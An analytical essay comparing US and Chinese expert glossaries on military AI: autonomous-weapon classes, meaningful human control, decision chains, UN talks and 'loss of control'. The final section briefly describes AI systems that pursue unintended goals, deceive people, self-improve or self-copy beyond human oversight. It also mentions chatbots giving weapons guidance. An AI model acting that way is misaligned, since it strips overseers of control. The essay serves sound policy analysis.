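The English edition also weakens the connection with control. In Chinese, both passages state that weapons should be 可控 ("controllable"), but the English entry on autonomous weapons uses "manageable". The English describes the bans that China opposes as "general", but the Chinese word, 笼统, also suggests that such bans are vague and lump unlike things together.

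### Four weapons under both texts

Neither team has published a list of real weapons sorted by its own rules. An outsider produced the results below by applying the published wording, and officials in either country might dispute them. The last column assumes that a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable.

| Weapon | In US terms | Chinese marks it has | Chinese class |
|---|---|---|---|
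| Remotely piloted drone | Not autonomous | Lethality | Neither, because it has little autonomy |
| Ship's defensive gun in automatic mode, which an operator can stop | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Lethality | Acceptable |
| Anti-radar loitering munition that nobody can recall | Autonomous | Lethality, full autonomy, no termination | Neither |
| The same munition, able to learn in the field | Autonomous | Lethality, full autonomy, no termination, evolution | Neither |

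A remotely piloted drone doesn't select targets, because a pilot on the ground finds the target and fires. If its missile then homes in on the vehicle the pilot chose, the missile is semi-autonomous in US terms. The drone falls outside the Chinese proposal. It isn't "unacceptable" because the pilot is in control throughout, and it isn't "acceptable" because that class is for weapons with a relatively high degree of autonomy.

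A ship's defensive gun, such as the American Phalanx, shoots down incoming missiles that may be only seconds away. In automatic mode, its radar finds the missile and the gun fires without an order, though an operator can stop it. This closely matches the American experts' definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The gun also fits the acceptable class if supervision counts as human control, which it probably does. But a Chinese engineer might object that the gun follows a predetermined pattern. Under the Chinese list's distinction, it would then be automatic rather than autonomous, and the working paper wouldn't apply to it.

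An anti-radar munition of the kind described earlier dives on any radar whose signal matches a stored pattern, and it is autonomous in US terms. In this example it has no radio link, so nobody can call it back. It has three of the Chinese marks, because it can kill a radar crew, nobody controls it after launch, and nobody can end its operation. But it attacks only radars of certain types, which is hard to describe as killing regardless of target, and it doesn't learn. If a weapon must have all the marks to be unacceptable, this munition isn't unacceptable. It isn't acceptable either, because it isn't always under human control and nobody can suspend it.

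Full autonomy is the most doubtful of the three marks. An officer chose the area and the radar types before launch. If the "entire process" of the mission includes that planning, the munition was under some human control and has only two of the three marks. The Chinese text refers to the process of *carrying out* the mission (执行任务), so the process seems more likely to start at launch, but the experts don't specify a starting point.

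Suppose the munition can now learn, updating its stored patterns from the signals it detects in flight. It may start to attack a kind of radar that its designers never considered. Its US classification doesn't change, because the directive's definition doesn't depend on learning. Under the Chinese criteria, it gains the characteristic of evolution and now has four of the five. It still attacks only radars, so it lacks the fifth and, on the cumulative reading, escapes the ban even though nobody can stop it or fully predict what it will do.

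An ordinary pressure-triggered landmine has four of the five characteristics in China's definition. It can kill, nobody controls it once it is laid, nobody can switch it off remotely, and it explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. It lacks the fifth, evolution, because it cannot learn, so it falls outside China's proposed ban. The American directive excludes mines by name.

The gap that the anti-radar munition falls into disappears if the working paper, which asks states to divide autonomous weapons into two classes, means every such weapon to belong to one or the other. The munition would then count as acceptable by default, and the conditions on human control and suspension would be rules for weapons in that class. The munition breaks those rules, so nobody could lawfully use it. The Chinese wording gives this reading some support, since "should always remain under human control"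 (应始终处于人类控制之下) sounds like a rule. But "people can suspend its operation at any time" reads as a description, and it is odd to call a weapon "acceptable" if no one may use it. The Chinese experts mixed rule and definition in the same way in their entry on intelligent weapons.

### Why China proposes such a narrow ban

The list reproduces China's argument that autonomy causes humanitarian concern only in certain functions. A highly autonomous reconnaissance drone may harm nobody, because its autonomy isn't part of the killing chain. Even within that chain, a weapon that observes or judges by itself doesn't necessarily kill indiscriminately. Sweeping bans or restrictions could therefore damage states' legitimate defences, and even their right to use the technology peacefully. China prefers rules that vary with the situation and the degree of autonomy.

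A ban on everything that meets the American definition would indeed prohibit the ship's gun, which protects the crew by reacting to missiles faster than any sailor could. The United States doesn't want such a ban either.

Critics of the Chinese position object that the proposal prohibits almost nothing. No commander wants a weapon that ignores instructions, kills everyone it encounters and changes in ways its owner can't foresee, so a state gives up nothing by renouncing it. The four weapons support this objection on the cumulative reading, since the ban wouldn't cover even the learning munition, which is among the most alarming plausible weapons.

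The Chinese reply is that the ban is only half of the proposal, because states would also regulate the acceptable weapons, and that the phrase "not limited to" leaves the list of characteristics open. This is fair if the conditions for acceptable weapons are binding. A rule that people must be able to suspend every autonomous weapon at any time would prohibit the anti-radar munition, and would probably cause problems for many armed forces whose missiles and drones lose their radio links to jamming. If the conditions only describe the weapons that China finds unobjectionable, the critics are right. The wording allows both readings. The Chinese experts reprinted it without choosing one, and had a reason not to, since it was their government's negotiating text.

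### The American definition under revision

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The American glossary quotes the 2023 version, which may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security requiring the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year afterwards. As of early December, the 2023 version still seemed to be the latest public one.

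The memorandum's main purpose, according to DefenseScoop, was to speed up the use of AI, and it reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements. A week after it came out, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that he was worried the revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. Hegseth had already ordered suppliers in January to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. By July, a Senate panel had approved its own rules on autonomous weapons.

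Gallego also writes that the directive's procedures ensure, among other things, that weapons "allow for termination". The Pentagon thus makes termination a condition for fielding a weapon, while China makes its absence part of the definition of an unacceptable one. Gallego's phrase doesn't specify who must terminate the weapon, so a munition that nobody can recall might still satisfy it by destroying itself after a set time.

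Others want tighter definitions. According to the article in Just Security, it isn't clear how well the Pentagon's categories apply to different kinds of target groups, or to new platforms that use AI in new ways. A soldier who tells a munition to attack "the tanks in that valley" has arguably selected a group of targets, and the munition arguably selects each tank. Whether the munition is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on which of these counts as selecting the target. If the new directive settles this by changing the central sentence, the American glossary will be quoting superseded policy, as its introduction warns could happen.

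### The definition in the UN talks

The UN talks now have a definition too, in the expert group's report of 4 September 2026. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target with fatal results, without its operator stepping in. Nearly 130 countries agreed to the text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), which described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

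The core of the UN definition is close to the American one, since it depends on a weapon's capability to select and engage targets without an operator. It also requires lethality, as the Chinese paper does and the American directive does not, but it includes none of the Chinese paper's other criteria. The anti-radar munition would probably meet the UN definition, whether or not it can learn, because it can kill the people at the radar. The ship's gun is less certain to meet it because its usual target is a missile with nobody on board.

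The group worked by consensus, so China evidently did not block a definition that contains only one of China's five characteristics. This was not necessarily a concession, because the definition describes which weapons the talks cover, and China can still argue that states should ban only a small subset of them.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, Aurel Sari considers the paragraph a mixed success. An earlier draft, from June, referred to "functionally integrated technological components", which meant that a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it. A weather station that sent useful data to a missile battery would not be part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The chair of the talks held that the replacement, "operating together", conveys the same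 meaning in words that delegations are less likely to understand differently. Sari doubts this because, in a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the part that finds a target and the part that confirms it may change from one attack to the next. Nobody could then say beforehand which combination is the weapon, and equipment that merely might feed into an attack could need the legal review that the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons.

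The two glossaries also differ on how closely the parts of a weapons system must be connected. The Chinese experts define a weapons system as an orderly combination of "functionally interrelated" (功能上相互关联) weapons and equipment, which resembles the wording that negotiators dropped. The American definition includes related services and personnel and is at least as loose as "operating together". A Chinese and an American delegate could therefore both accept the UN paragraph while understanding "weapons system" as their own glossary defines it.

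The paragraph is still not part of any treaty. At the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, from 16 to 21 November 2026, a clear majority of states at first backed negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was then cut back. Russia's delegation would not accept the word "negotiate", and reportedly said that it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. At about two in the morning on the last day, the draft still called on states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

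States therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without settling its content or legal force. Løvold, who clearly wanted a treaty, holds Russia and the United States jointly responsible, though most of the refusals he recounts from that last night were Russian. He doesn't mention China in his account. The mandate no longer includes the wording that most obviously supported China's proposal to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others, and because the new process works by consensus, any single state can keep a ban out of the instrument.

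## Human control, human judgment and the chain of decision

Governments that disagree about which autonomous weapons to prohibit usually agree that people should keep control of the rest, often called "meaningful human control". A policy brief from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025) traces the concern to the mid-2010s and treats "human oversight" and "human judgement" as variations on it. The UN group agreed early on that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but not on what this requires them to do.

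Both glossaries have an entry for the phrase. In the Brookings list, the American experts quote Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who give it three components: a weapon's operators make "informed, conscious decisions" about using it; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful; and design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon's use. Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 US directive on autonomy in weapons, and Horowitz ran the Pentagon office that rewrote it for the 2023 version.

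In the CISS list, the Chinese experts say that meaningful human control is "not an official military term" but an idea from scholars' papers. As they understand it, people confirm at the critical points of a mission, such as target verification, targeting and the moment before a strike, and the mission doesn't rely exclusively on predictions or judgments from sensors or the weapon itself.

The phrase isn't official in the United States either, although the American experts don't mention this. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law journal article by an American major, argues that the Defense Department should have meaningful human control of AI, which suggests that the department hasn't already adopted the standard.

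### Approval without information, and information without approval

The American definition depends on what people know and how well they have prepared, while the Chinese definition depends on whether a person acts at certain moments. The two usually give the same result, but they differ when the person who approves a strike knows very little, or when a well-informed person isn't there to approve it.

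Suppose software marks vehicles as hostile on an operator's screen. For each one, the operator presses a key to verify the target, another to lock on and a third to fire. Forty vehicles appear in an hour, and the operator sees only a small image and a confidence score for each. Read literally, the Chinese definition covers this case because a person has confirmed at all three points, but the American definition doesn't, because the operator knows too little to tell whether any of the strikes is lawful.

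The Chinese experts could argue that if the operator adds nothing to the software's verdict, the mission relies exclusively on the machine's judgment, which their definition rules out. That reading is fair and probably closer to what they intended. But the entry doesn't specify what the operator must know before confirming, so an armed force that wanted to call this system compliant could do so.

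Sun Chenghao of CISS, a contributor to the Chinese glossary, wrote in a reply to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that in many systems with a nominal human role, that role is "often reduced to formal approval or symbolic oversight". Sun wants the credibility of human control to be demonstrable. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) proposes US–Chinese cooperation on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, because neither military can assume that it is immune, especially under stress.

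Suppose a commander spends a morning studying ten square kilometres of desert. Intelligence shows an armoured column there and no civilians, and a legal adviser agrees that the column is a lawful target. The commander launches a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to attack) that engineers have tested against that type of tank. The munition has no radio link. Twenty minutes later it picks out a tank and dives. The launch satisfies the American definition because the commander made an informed decision about a tested weapon. It fails the Chinese one because nobody confirmed the target when the munition found it or locked on to it. The launch itself does not count as confirmation before the strike, since there was no particular tank to confirm at that point.

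Whether the commander meets the American definition depends on how long the information stays true. If the munition circled for six hours and refugees began to cross the area, what the commander knew at launch would no longer be enough. The American entry sets no time limit, so any limit has to be inferred from the word "sufficient."

The table applies the published wording to these cases and three others. The results are an outsider's reading.

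| Case | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| A drone pilot watches a vehicle for an hour, consults a lawyer and fires a tested AI-guided missile | Met | Met |
| The same pilot fires a missile whose new AI seeker nobody has tested | Not met | Met |
| A hurried operator approves each strike from a label on a screen | Not met | Met, if read literally |
| A well-informed commander launches a tested loitering munition that has no radio link | Met, while the information stays accurate | Not met |
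| A trained crew sets a ship's gun to automatic and stands ready to stop it | Probably met | Not met, unless leaving it alone counts as confirming |

The Chinese list is not entirely consistent about the ship's gun. The gun probably belongs to the acceptable class in the working paper that the list reprints, but it doesn't meet the list's definition of meaningful human control, because the crew supervises it without confirming each incoming missile. The experts may not have noticed this, or they may have seen no need to reconcile a government paper with a phrase that has no official standing.

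An advantage of confirmations is that they leave a record, so an investigator could establish whether somebody pressed the key. It is much harder to prove that a decision was "informed" or "conscious". The American approach rules out approval given without real consideration, and it still allows weapons that lose their radio link to jamming. Its weakness is that a military judges for itself whether its commanders knew enough.

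Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, call the requirement of human approval for every lethal act a solution "as obvious as it is wrong", because by the time an AI system prompts someone to approve or veto a strike, it is far too late. This objection applies more strongly to the Chinese definition than to the American one, although some of the Chinese checkpoints come before the strike. Last-moment approval can still help, since a person who recognises a school bus on the screen can refuse.

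### "Purposeful" human control

The Chinese edition from CISS titles the entry on "meaningful human control" 有目的的人类控制, literally "purposeful human control". The ordinary Chinese for "meaningful" is 有意义的, and 有意义的人类控制 appears to be the usual form in Chinese texts on the UN debate. The English edition has "meaningful", so its readers can't see that the Chinese experts chose a different word.

A hurried operator who presses each key on purpose has purposeful control, but few people would call it meaningful. According to Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, "meaningful" reflects a broad agreement that simply approving what AI suggests isn't sufficient. The same argument works in Chinese with 有意义的 ("meaningful") but is much weaker with 有目的的 ("purposeful").

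The experts don't explain their choice. They may have found 有意义 too vague, since in everyday Chinese it often means "worthwhile", or they may have wanted to stress that a person intends the result. The choice probably didn't affect the definition under the heading, which contains neither adjective. But it could make documents harder to compare. A Chinese official who knew only the CISS phrase might not realise that a UN text using 有意义的人类控制 was about the same idea, and a search for one phrase would miss texts that use only the other.

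### Why American policy refers to judgment

The American list has a separate entry for "human judgment" among its terms on trustworthy AI. The entry is a quotation from Directive 3000.09, which requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The entry defines neither "judgment" nor "appropriate".

The American delegation explained in a 2018 working paper for the UN talks why it preferred "judgment" to "control". The paper described an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but presses a button by reflex to approve whatever strikes the weapon recommends. The delegation argued that this operator has control but exercises little or no judgment, which would make "control" the weaker standard.

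There is also a practical reason, which the American list's entry on command and control helps explain. Following joint doctrine (the rules shared by all the US armed services), the experts describe control as a commander's direction of forces, a form of communication. "Control requires the ability to communicate," they write. In that sense, nobody controls a munition after its radio link fails. A policy requiring control until impact could therefore forbid many weapons, including the commander's loitering munition. The commander can exercise judgment earlier, when choosing the weapon, the area and the time.

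Horowitz and Scharre avoid the problem because their definition of meaningful human control covers *the use of* the weapon, including the decision to launch it. It is close to what the directive means by judgment, which isn't surprising, since they helped write the directive. An American reader who finds "control" in one entry and "judgment" in another may therefore see little conflict between them, but a Chinese reader could easily see one, because the Chinese definition of meaningful human control puts people at points after the launch.

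Critics of the American standard usually attack the word "appropriate". The United States has defended the word as deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgment differs across weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon. The right amount does differ, since a sailor facing a supersonic missile has less time to deliberate than a pilot watching a house. But a standard that adapts to every circumstance also makes it hard for an outsider to show that anyone has broken it.

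American policy also uses some of the vocabulary of control. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026), the June 2026 presidential memorandum that ordered a revision of the directive also instructs the Pentagon to make advanced AI "reliable, steerable, controllable, and accountable". Here "controllable" describes a quality of the software, while "judgment" in the directive describes what people do.

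### Controllability as human control

The Chinese list combines human control and human judgment in its entry on controllability (可控性). The entry begins by giving "human control" (人类控制) as another name for the term. It requires human judgment at every stage, from research and development to deployment and use, so that people can effectively direct, supervise, evaluate, intervene in, suspend or terminate what an AI system does. It also calls for accountability mechanisms that make humans ultimately responsible.

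"Human judgment" (人类的判断) is part of what the Chinese experts mean by human control. An American who said that the United States requires judgment *rather than* control would puzzle a Chinese colleague who had this entry in mind, because the entry describes judgment as a means of control.

The Chinese list defines both "human control" and "meaningful human control". Human control covers the system's whole life and includes the power to stop it, while meaningful human control covers only confirmations during a mission. Adding "meaningful" therefore narrows the term, although in English it ought to make the standard stricter. The broader definition, in the entry on controllability, also has more authority because it draws on foreign ministry papers. It is probably the better guide to what Chinese officials mean when they call for human control over weapons.

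The American experts cover the same ideas in two entries. They define AI controllability as the ability to "understand, regulate, and manage" an AI system's decision-making process and its output. AI governability, whose definition comes from the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, is the ability to design systems that work as intended, to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate systems that misbehave. The American list therefore places most of what the Chinese experts mean by suspending and terminating under governability, and neither American entry mentions responsibility.

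If a drone had an off switch that always worked but a neural network that nobody could interpret, the American experts would have reason to call it governable but not fully controllable, because nobody could understand how it makes decisions. Under the Chinese definition, the off switch counts towards controllability. That definition doesn't mention understanding, which the Chinese experts cover under transparency and explainability. If negotiators agreed that military AI must be "controllable", an American engineer might start by studying how the network reaches its decisions, while a Chinese engineer might start by testing the switch.

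Equating 可控性 (controllability) with 人类控制 (human control) also makes it unclear whether a person must be doing anything. In English, an empty parked car can be "controllable", but a car "under control" has a driver. A Chinese speaker who follows the glossary can use either Chinese term for a system that people helped to shape and can step in to control. An American who hears this translated as "the weapon is under human control" may imagine an operator watching it at that moment.

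### Who acts in the chain of decision

The most surprising difference is in the "chain of decision" (决策链), the sequence of steps between finding a target and ending a mission. Both sides list the same six steps, either in the heading or in the entry beneath it. The Chinese experts define all six and describe the first two as actions by the AI system. The American experts skip the steps in their own heading and give four terms from military doctrine instead. The heading probably came from the Chinese side.

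| Step in the Chinese list | Who acts, according to the Chinese experts | Nearest American entry |
|---|---|---|
| Target identification (目标识别) | The AI system, using sensor data | Target acquisition; positive identification |
| Target confirmation (目标确认) | The AI system, which also confirms that the target is lawful | Target validation |
| Operation authorization (行动授权) | An unnamed party gives the AI system limited authority | None |
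| Decision confirmation (决策确认) | Unnamed "processes and mechanisms" review the AI system's decision | None |
| Task termination (任务终止) | Not specified | None under this heading |
| Task reset (任务重置) | Not specified | None |

The American entries describe work that commanders and their staffs have done for decades, and they were written without machine decision-makers in mind. Target development means examining an enemy's systems to decide what kind of action, and how much of it, would serve "the commander's specific objectives". Validation checks whether a planned target still matters, whether its location is accurate, how attacking it would affect other friendly operations, and whether the attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may fire).

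The American entries don't require people to do the work either. Positive identification may be based on visual recognition, electronic systems that distinguish friend from foe, or "other physics-based identification techniques". A program could apply all of these without contradicting the definition. The American definitions assume a human staff, but that assumption could stop being true without any change to the text.

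Doctrine shows signs of changing. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) relayed Western reports on an internal Pentagon document revising the rules for choosing targets. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so its summary deserves some caution. It quotes the document as saying that humans initiate actions under the current rules, while allowing for a possible move to systems in which AI initiates actions "under human control". If that summary is accurate, American doctrine may come to resemble the Chinese chain of decision more than the two glossaries suggest.

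The Chinese step of target confirmation conflicts most directly with the American approach. After identifying a target, the AI system verifies the target's identity and status, then makes the legal judgment that it is a legitimate object of attack under the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Under the American definition of meaningful human control, the operators themselves need enough information to ensure that their action is lawful. The law's rules on precautions also apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", whom lawyers generally take to be people.

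In the English edition, the step also seems to contradict the Chinese definition of meaningful human control. That definition requires people to confirm the target at verification, but in this step the AI system confirms it. The Chinese edition requires people to make the *final* confirmation (最后确认), and the English edition omits "final". Under the Chinese wording, the AI system can confirm a target first and a person can confirm it last, so both entries can be true of the same mission.

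That reading resolves the contradiction in the wording but doesn't solve the problem of the hurried operator. The person who makes the final confirmation receives a target that the software has already identified, verified and declared lawful. To disagree, that person would have to overrule a legal finding, possibly within seconds and without the evidence behind it. Sun, who helped to write the glossary, seems to favour a stronger human role than the chain of decision provides. In the reply to Sisson, Sun argued that in lethal operations even target identification must keep a human "in the loop", where the system can't proceed without a person, or "on the loop", where a person supervises and can step in. Sun argued that intelligence gathering and logistics, by contrast, could gradually move towards systems with no human in the loop at all.

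The second checkpoint also has a translation problem. The English edition has "targeting", but the Chinese is 锁定目标, "locking on to the target". In American doctrine, targeting is the whole process of choosing targets and matching weapons to them, and it can begin days before an attack. An American reader could conclude that a commander who approved a target list on Monday had confirmed "at targeting" for a strike on Thursday. The Chinese definition requires the person to confirm when the weapon locks on, so it is harder to satisfy than it looks in English.

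The term "operation authorization" raises the question of whether a machine can hold authority. The Chinese experts define the term as granting an AI system specific authority, within clear rules and limits, to make decisions and act "under human supervision and control". The American experts, drawing on joint doctrine, define command as authority and control as the act of directing forces. They write that personnel or systems may carry out control on the commander's behalf but often do not hold the authority themselves. An American officer could therefore accept that software directs a drone but object to saying that it has authority.

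The objection may stem partly from the translation. The Chinese word, 权限, can mean the extent of an official's powers, but it is also the everyday term for a user's permissions on a computer. A Chinese engineer might mean only that somebody has enabled certain functions. However, the same list uses 权限 for the powers of commanders at different levels, so the stronger meaning is possible too.

The entry on task termination gives examples of why a mission might end: the AI system has achieved its objective or run out of resources, outside events block it, or the task no longer has a purpose. The list is not exhaustive, but it oddly omits a human order to stop, the reason that matters most for human control. The entry on controllability covers this by including people's power to terminate an AI system's behaviour. The American list has no entry on ending a task and covers the nearest idea, deactivating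 a system that misbehaves, under governability.

### Decision points and command relationships

The two teams understand "decision point" differently, so a rule requiring "a human at every decision point" would be less precise than it sounds. The American experts take their definition from the Pentagon's dictionary, in which a decision point is "a point in space and time" when a commander or staff expects to make a key decision about a course of action. Planners can mark it on a map, for example at a river where the commander of an armoured brigade will have to choose between two bridges.

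Instead of defining 决策点, the literal translation of "decision point", the Chinese experts explained the closest concept in Chinese military usage, 定下决心, literally "to settle one's resolve". A commander receives a mission, grasps the higher commander's intention, judges the situation, and then decides what the troops will do. This is one person's act and is not tied to a fixed place. The staff, who can make the decision under the American definition, have no part in it. The English edition translates the phrase as "decision-making", which loses the sense of a commander's personal commitment.

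For an autonomous weapon, the American meaning would put a person at each moment that planners had anticipated. The weapon's unexpected choices, which worry people most, would have no decision point. The Chinese meaning might require only that a commander resolve on the operation before it begins. Under either meaning, the commander of the loitering munition could claim to have followed the rule, while a newspaper reader would probably have expected a person to approve the attack on the tank.

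The two sides differ less on "chain of command". The American experts define it as the succession of commanding officers from superior to subordinate. The Chinese experts equate it with 指挥关系, "command relationship", a continuous line of authority from the top of the command structure to the basic combat unit. Commanders can change these relationships when operations require it or when forces reorganise. In American doctrine, "command relationships" are the kinds of authority that commanders hold over forces, such as operational or tactical control. An interpreter who translated 指挥关系 literally could therefore lead an American officer to think of the type of authority instead of the line of officers.

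The American definition excludes software because each link in the chain is an officer. The Chinese definition describes levels and units, so it excludes software less clearly, though nothing in it suggests that the experts had software in mind. Whether software can be part of the chain may become more important. The Washington Examiner reported that the June memorandum calls for the revised directive to make AI respect "the chain of command", which implies that AI is subject to the chain rather than a link in it.

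Both teams agree that commanders exercise command and control over their forces. In the American account, control means telling a person what to do, whereas the Chinese definition of a command and control system covers commanders' control of troops, operations and weapon systems. "Controlling a weapon" is therefore an ordinary use of the Chinese term, but in American doctrine it is closer to a figure of speech. This may be another reason why "human control" appears more readily in Chinese policy than in American policy.

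### Proposals for human control in 2026

In September 2026, two years after the glossaries appeared, an American and a Chinese participant in the dialogue, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, published separate proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

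Sisson wants humans to keep sole authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems, or on its strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall into someone else's hands, and the country under attack might not be able to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack. Jiang proposes that neither side let AI decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attack nuclear command systems, and would also protect infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare.

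Jiang's proposals include a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy. The glossaries show that this worry is reasonable. If both governments promised meaningful human control but relied on their own experts' definitions, the United States could deploy a loitering munition with no radio link, China could deploy a system with a hurried operator at a screen, and each could accuse the other of breaking the promise.

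A shared definition could combine the two tests, for example by requiring that an informed person confirm each target at lock-on and that engineers have tested the weapon. That would exclude rubber-stamp approval and the munition that nobody can reach, but it would also exclude the ship's gun unless the two sides made an exception for defence against missiles. Neither military is likely to accept the combination for every weapon. A definition that required only one of the tests would be easier to agree on, but it would permit everything that either country permits and so wouldn't address Jiang's concern.

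In a cyberattack there may be no moment of lock-on for a person to confirm. Sisson's rule avoids part of this problem because it concerns who starts an attack. But a person could start an operation against one network and let the software choose which others to enter, and it is unclear whether entering each new network counts as starting another attack.

Other participants have suggested limiting the rule to situations where human approval is practical. In another reply to Sisson's earlier article, Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation, proposed mutual pledges for peacetime encounters, such as when fighters intercept an aircraft or one navy shadows another's ships. Any use of weapons would need "affirmative human authorization", whether or not the platform used AI. His proposal is close to the Chinese definition of meaningful human control because it depends on a person's act, not on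 how much that person knows. Crews usually have more time to decide in peacetime, and firing by accident may be far more dangerous than firing late.

In the June 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues, Sun proposed that the principle of human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons should also cover other strategic systems with high deterrence value. Sun acknowledged that the definition and scope of these systems need further discussion, which could begin in Track II talks. Sun also suggested breaking nuclear scenarios into steps of deployment and decision-making and identifying the risks at each step. This would be more useful than the phrase "human control" alone, because the two sides would have to specify who does what.

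The leaders' wording is looser than any of this. In November 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reported the US Treasury secretary's account of the agreement. Both the hurried operator and the commander in the desert count as "involved".

### Control wording in the UN weapons talks

The UN weapons talks have tried to combine the two vocabularies. The chair's working drafts from 2024 and 2025 used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Judgement" is the American term, "control" is the one most other delegations prefer, and "context-appropriate" is close to the "appropriate levels" in American policy. Because the phrase includes both terms, a delegation could argue that judgment before launch isn't enough, or that a particular context doesn't require control during flight.

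China also has reason to be comfortable with the wording. According to AsiaOne, Shen Jian, its disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026 that weapons should remain under human control. The Chinese glossary's definition of controllability already treats human judgment as part of human control. The American delegation could cite Directive 3000.09 and the Chinese delegation could cite the definition of controllability, and neither military would have to change what it does.

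The phrase does not bind any state. The definition the UN group adopted in September 2026 identifies the weapons but does not establish how much people must know or do, and the November mandate for an instrument leaves the standard of human control open. Yang reported that Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, had already told an audience at Tsinghua that a major global convention was unlikely in the short term.

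## Loss of control, safety and escalation

In January 2026 the two teams turned from human control to loss of control. In the Brookings list, the American experts define loss of control as "a context in which humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". They add that it can result from misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers didn't intend, or from a system's ability to deceive people, improve itself or copy itself.

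Those causes come from the debate about very advanced AI, where "loss of control" has become a fixed expression. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds the phrase in a California law, a US Senate bill, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the safety policies of some AI companies. An American official who hears it will probably think of a machine that outwits the people running it.

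In the CISS paper on loss of control (失控), the military lawyer Li Qiang notes that Chinese speakers also use the term for a skidding car or a person who loses their temper. Li found no settled definition of it for AI in Chinese writing, where it usually serves as the opposite of control (控制). Li proposes that an AI system is out of control if it fails to run in line with the goals that people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise its operation and intervene in it.

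The first part of Li's definition has no American equivalent. Li considers a system 失控 (out of control) if it does the wrong thing, even if someone can switch it off at once. In the American entry, misalignment matters only when it leaves people unable to direct or oversee the system.

The definitions also differ in their use of "and" and "or". "Unable to direct or oversee" normally means unable to do either, so under that wording people who can still watch a system haven't lost control of it. The second part of Li's definition joins supervision and intervention with "and", so under his, people who can watch but not intervene have lost control. The experts may not have considered these words this closely, but lawyers reading an agreement would.

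### A drone, a chatbot and an AI that evades shutdown

Suppose a corrupted map sends a reconnaissance drone forty kilometres past its search area and into another country's airspace, and the operator notices and calls it back. Under Li's definition, the drone was out of control until it turned round, because it wasn't doing what people had sent it to do. Under the American definition, nobody lost control. If the radio link had also failed and the operator could only follow the drone on radar, the second part of Li's definition would apply too. Whether anyone had lost control under the American definition would then depend on the "or" in it.

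This could cause misunderstandings on the AI incident reporting line that US officials announced in September 2026. A Chinese officer might describe a drone as 失控, meaning that it has a navigation fault. An interpreter would correctly translate this as "loss of control", and the American at the other end might worry that the drone was resisting its operators.

Read literally, both definitions would class a successful strike by the loitering munition with no radio link as a loss of control. The munition destroys the tank it was built to find, as the commander wanted, but nobody can direct it, oversee it or intervene after launch. The two teams almost certainly did not intend this. The word "loss" suggests that people had control and expected to keep it, and neither definition includes that condition.

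Li's use of 失控 (loss of control) includes cases that Americans would call misuse. Li lists two particular kinds. One is an AI agent that leaves its predetermined course, with unpredictable physical consequences. The other is loss of control over knowledge and capabilities relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, an item Li took from China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, an official document of 2025. This second kind would include a terrorist getting useful instructions for making a nerve agent from a chatbot. In American terms, the company running the chatbot would not have lost control of it, because the company could still read the exchange and shut the service down.

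The terrorist example fits badly under Li's own definition, which is about AI systems. In that example, knowledge escapes control and the existing controls on weapons fail. The chatbot arguably departed from its intended goal, since its developers wanted it to refuse. But a model released without any refusal training would have no such goal, and it would be more dangerous.

Li's colleagues sort the risks differently, and so does Li elsewhere. A March 2026 CISS collection on AI and non-state actors treats help with such weapons as misuse (滥用). In it, Xiao Qian cites RAND research in which three models from 2024 gave fairly accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Li's own chapter also counts it as misuse when attackers manipulate a model into producing harmful content. In CISS's June 2026 collection, Sun Chenghao lists AI agents' loss of control (失控) among the technical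 risks and terrorists' use of AI among the application risks. Li's broad sense of 失控 may therefore be one scholar's reading of an official framework more than the team's settled usage.

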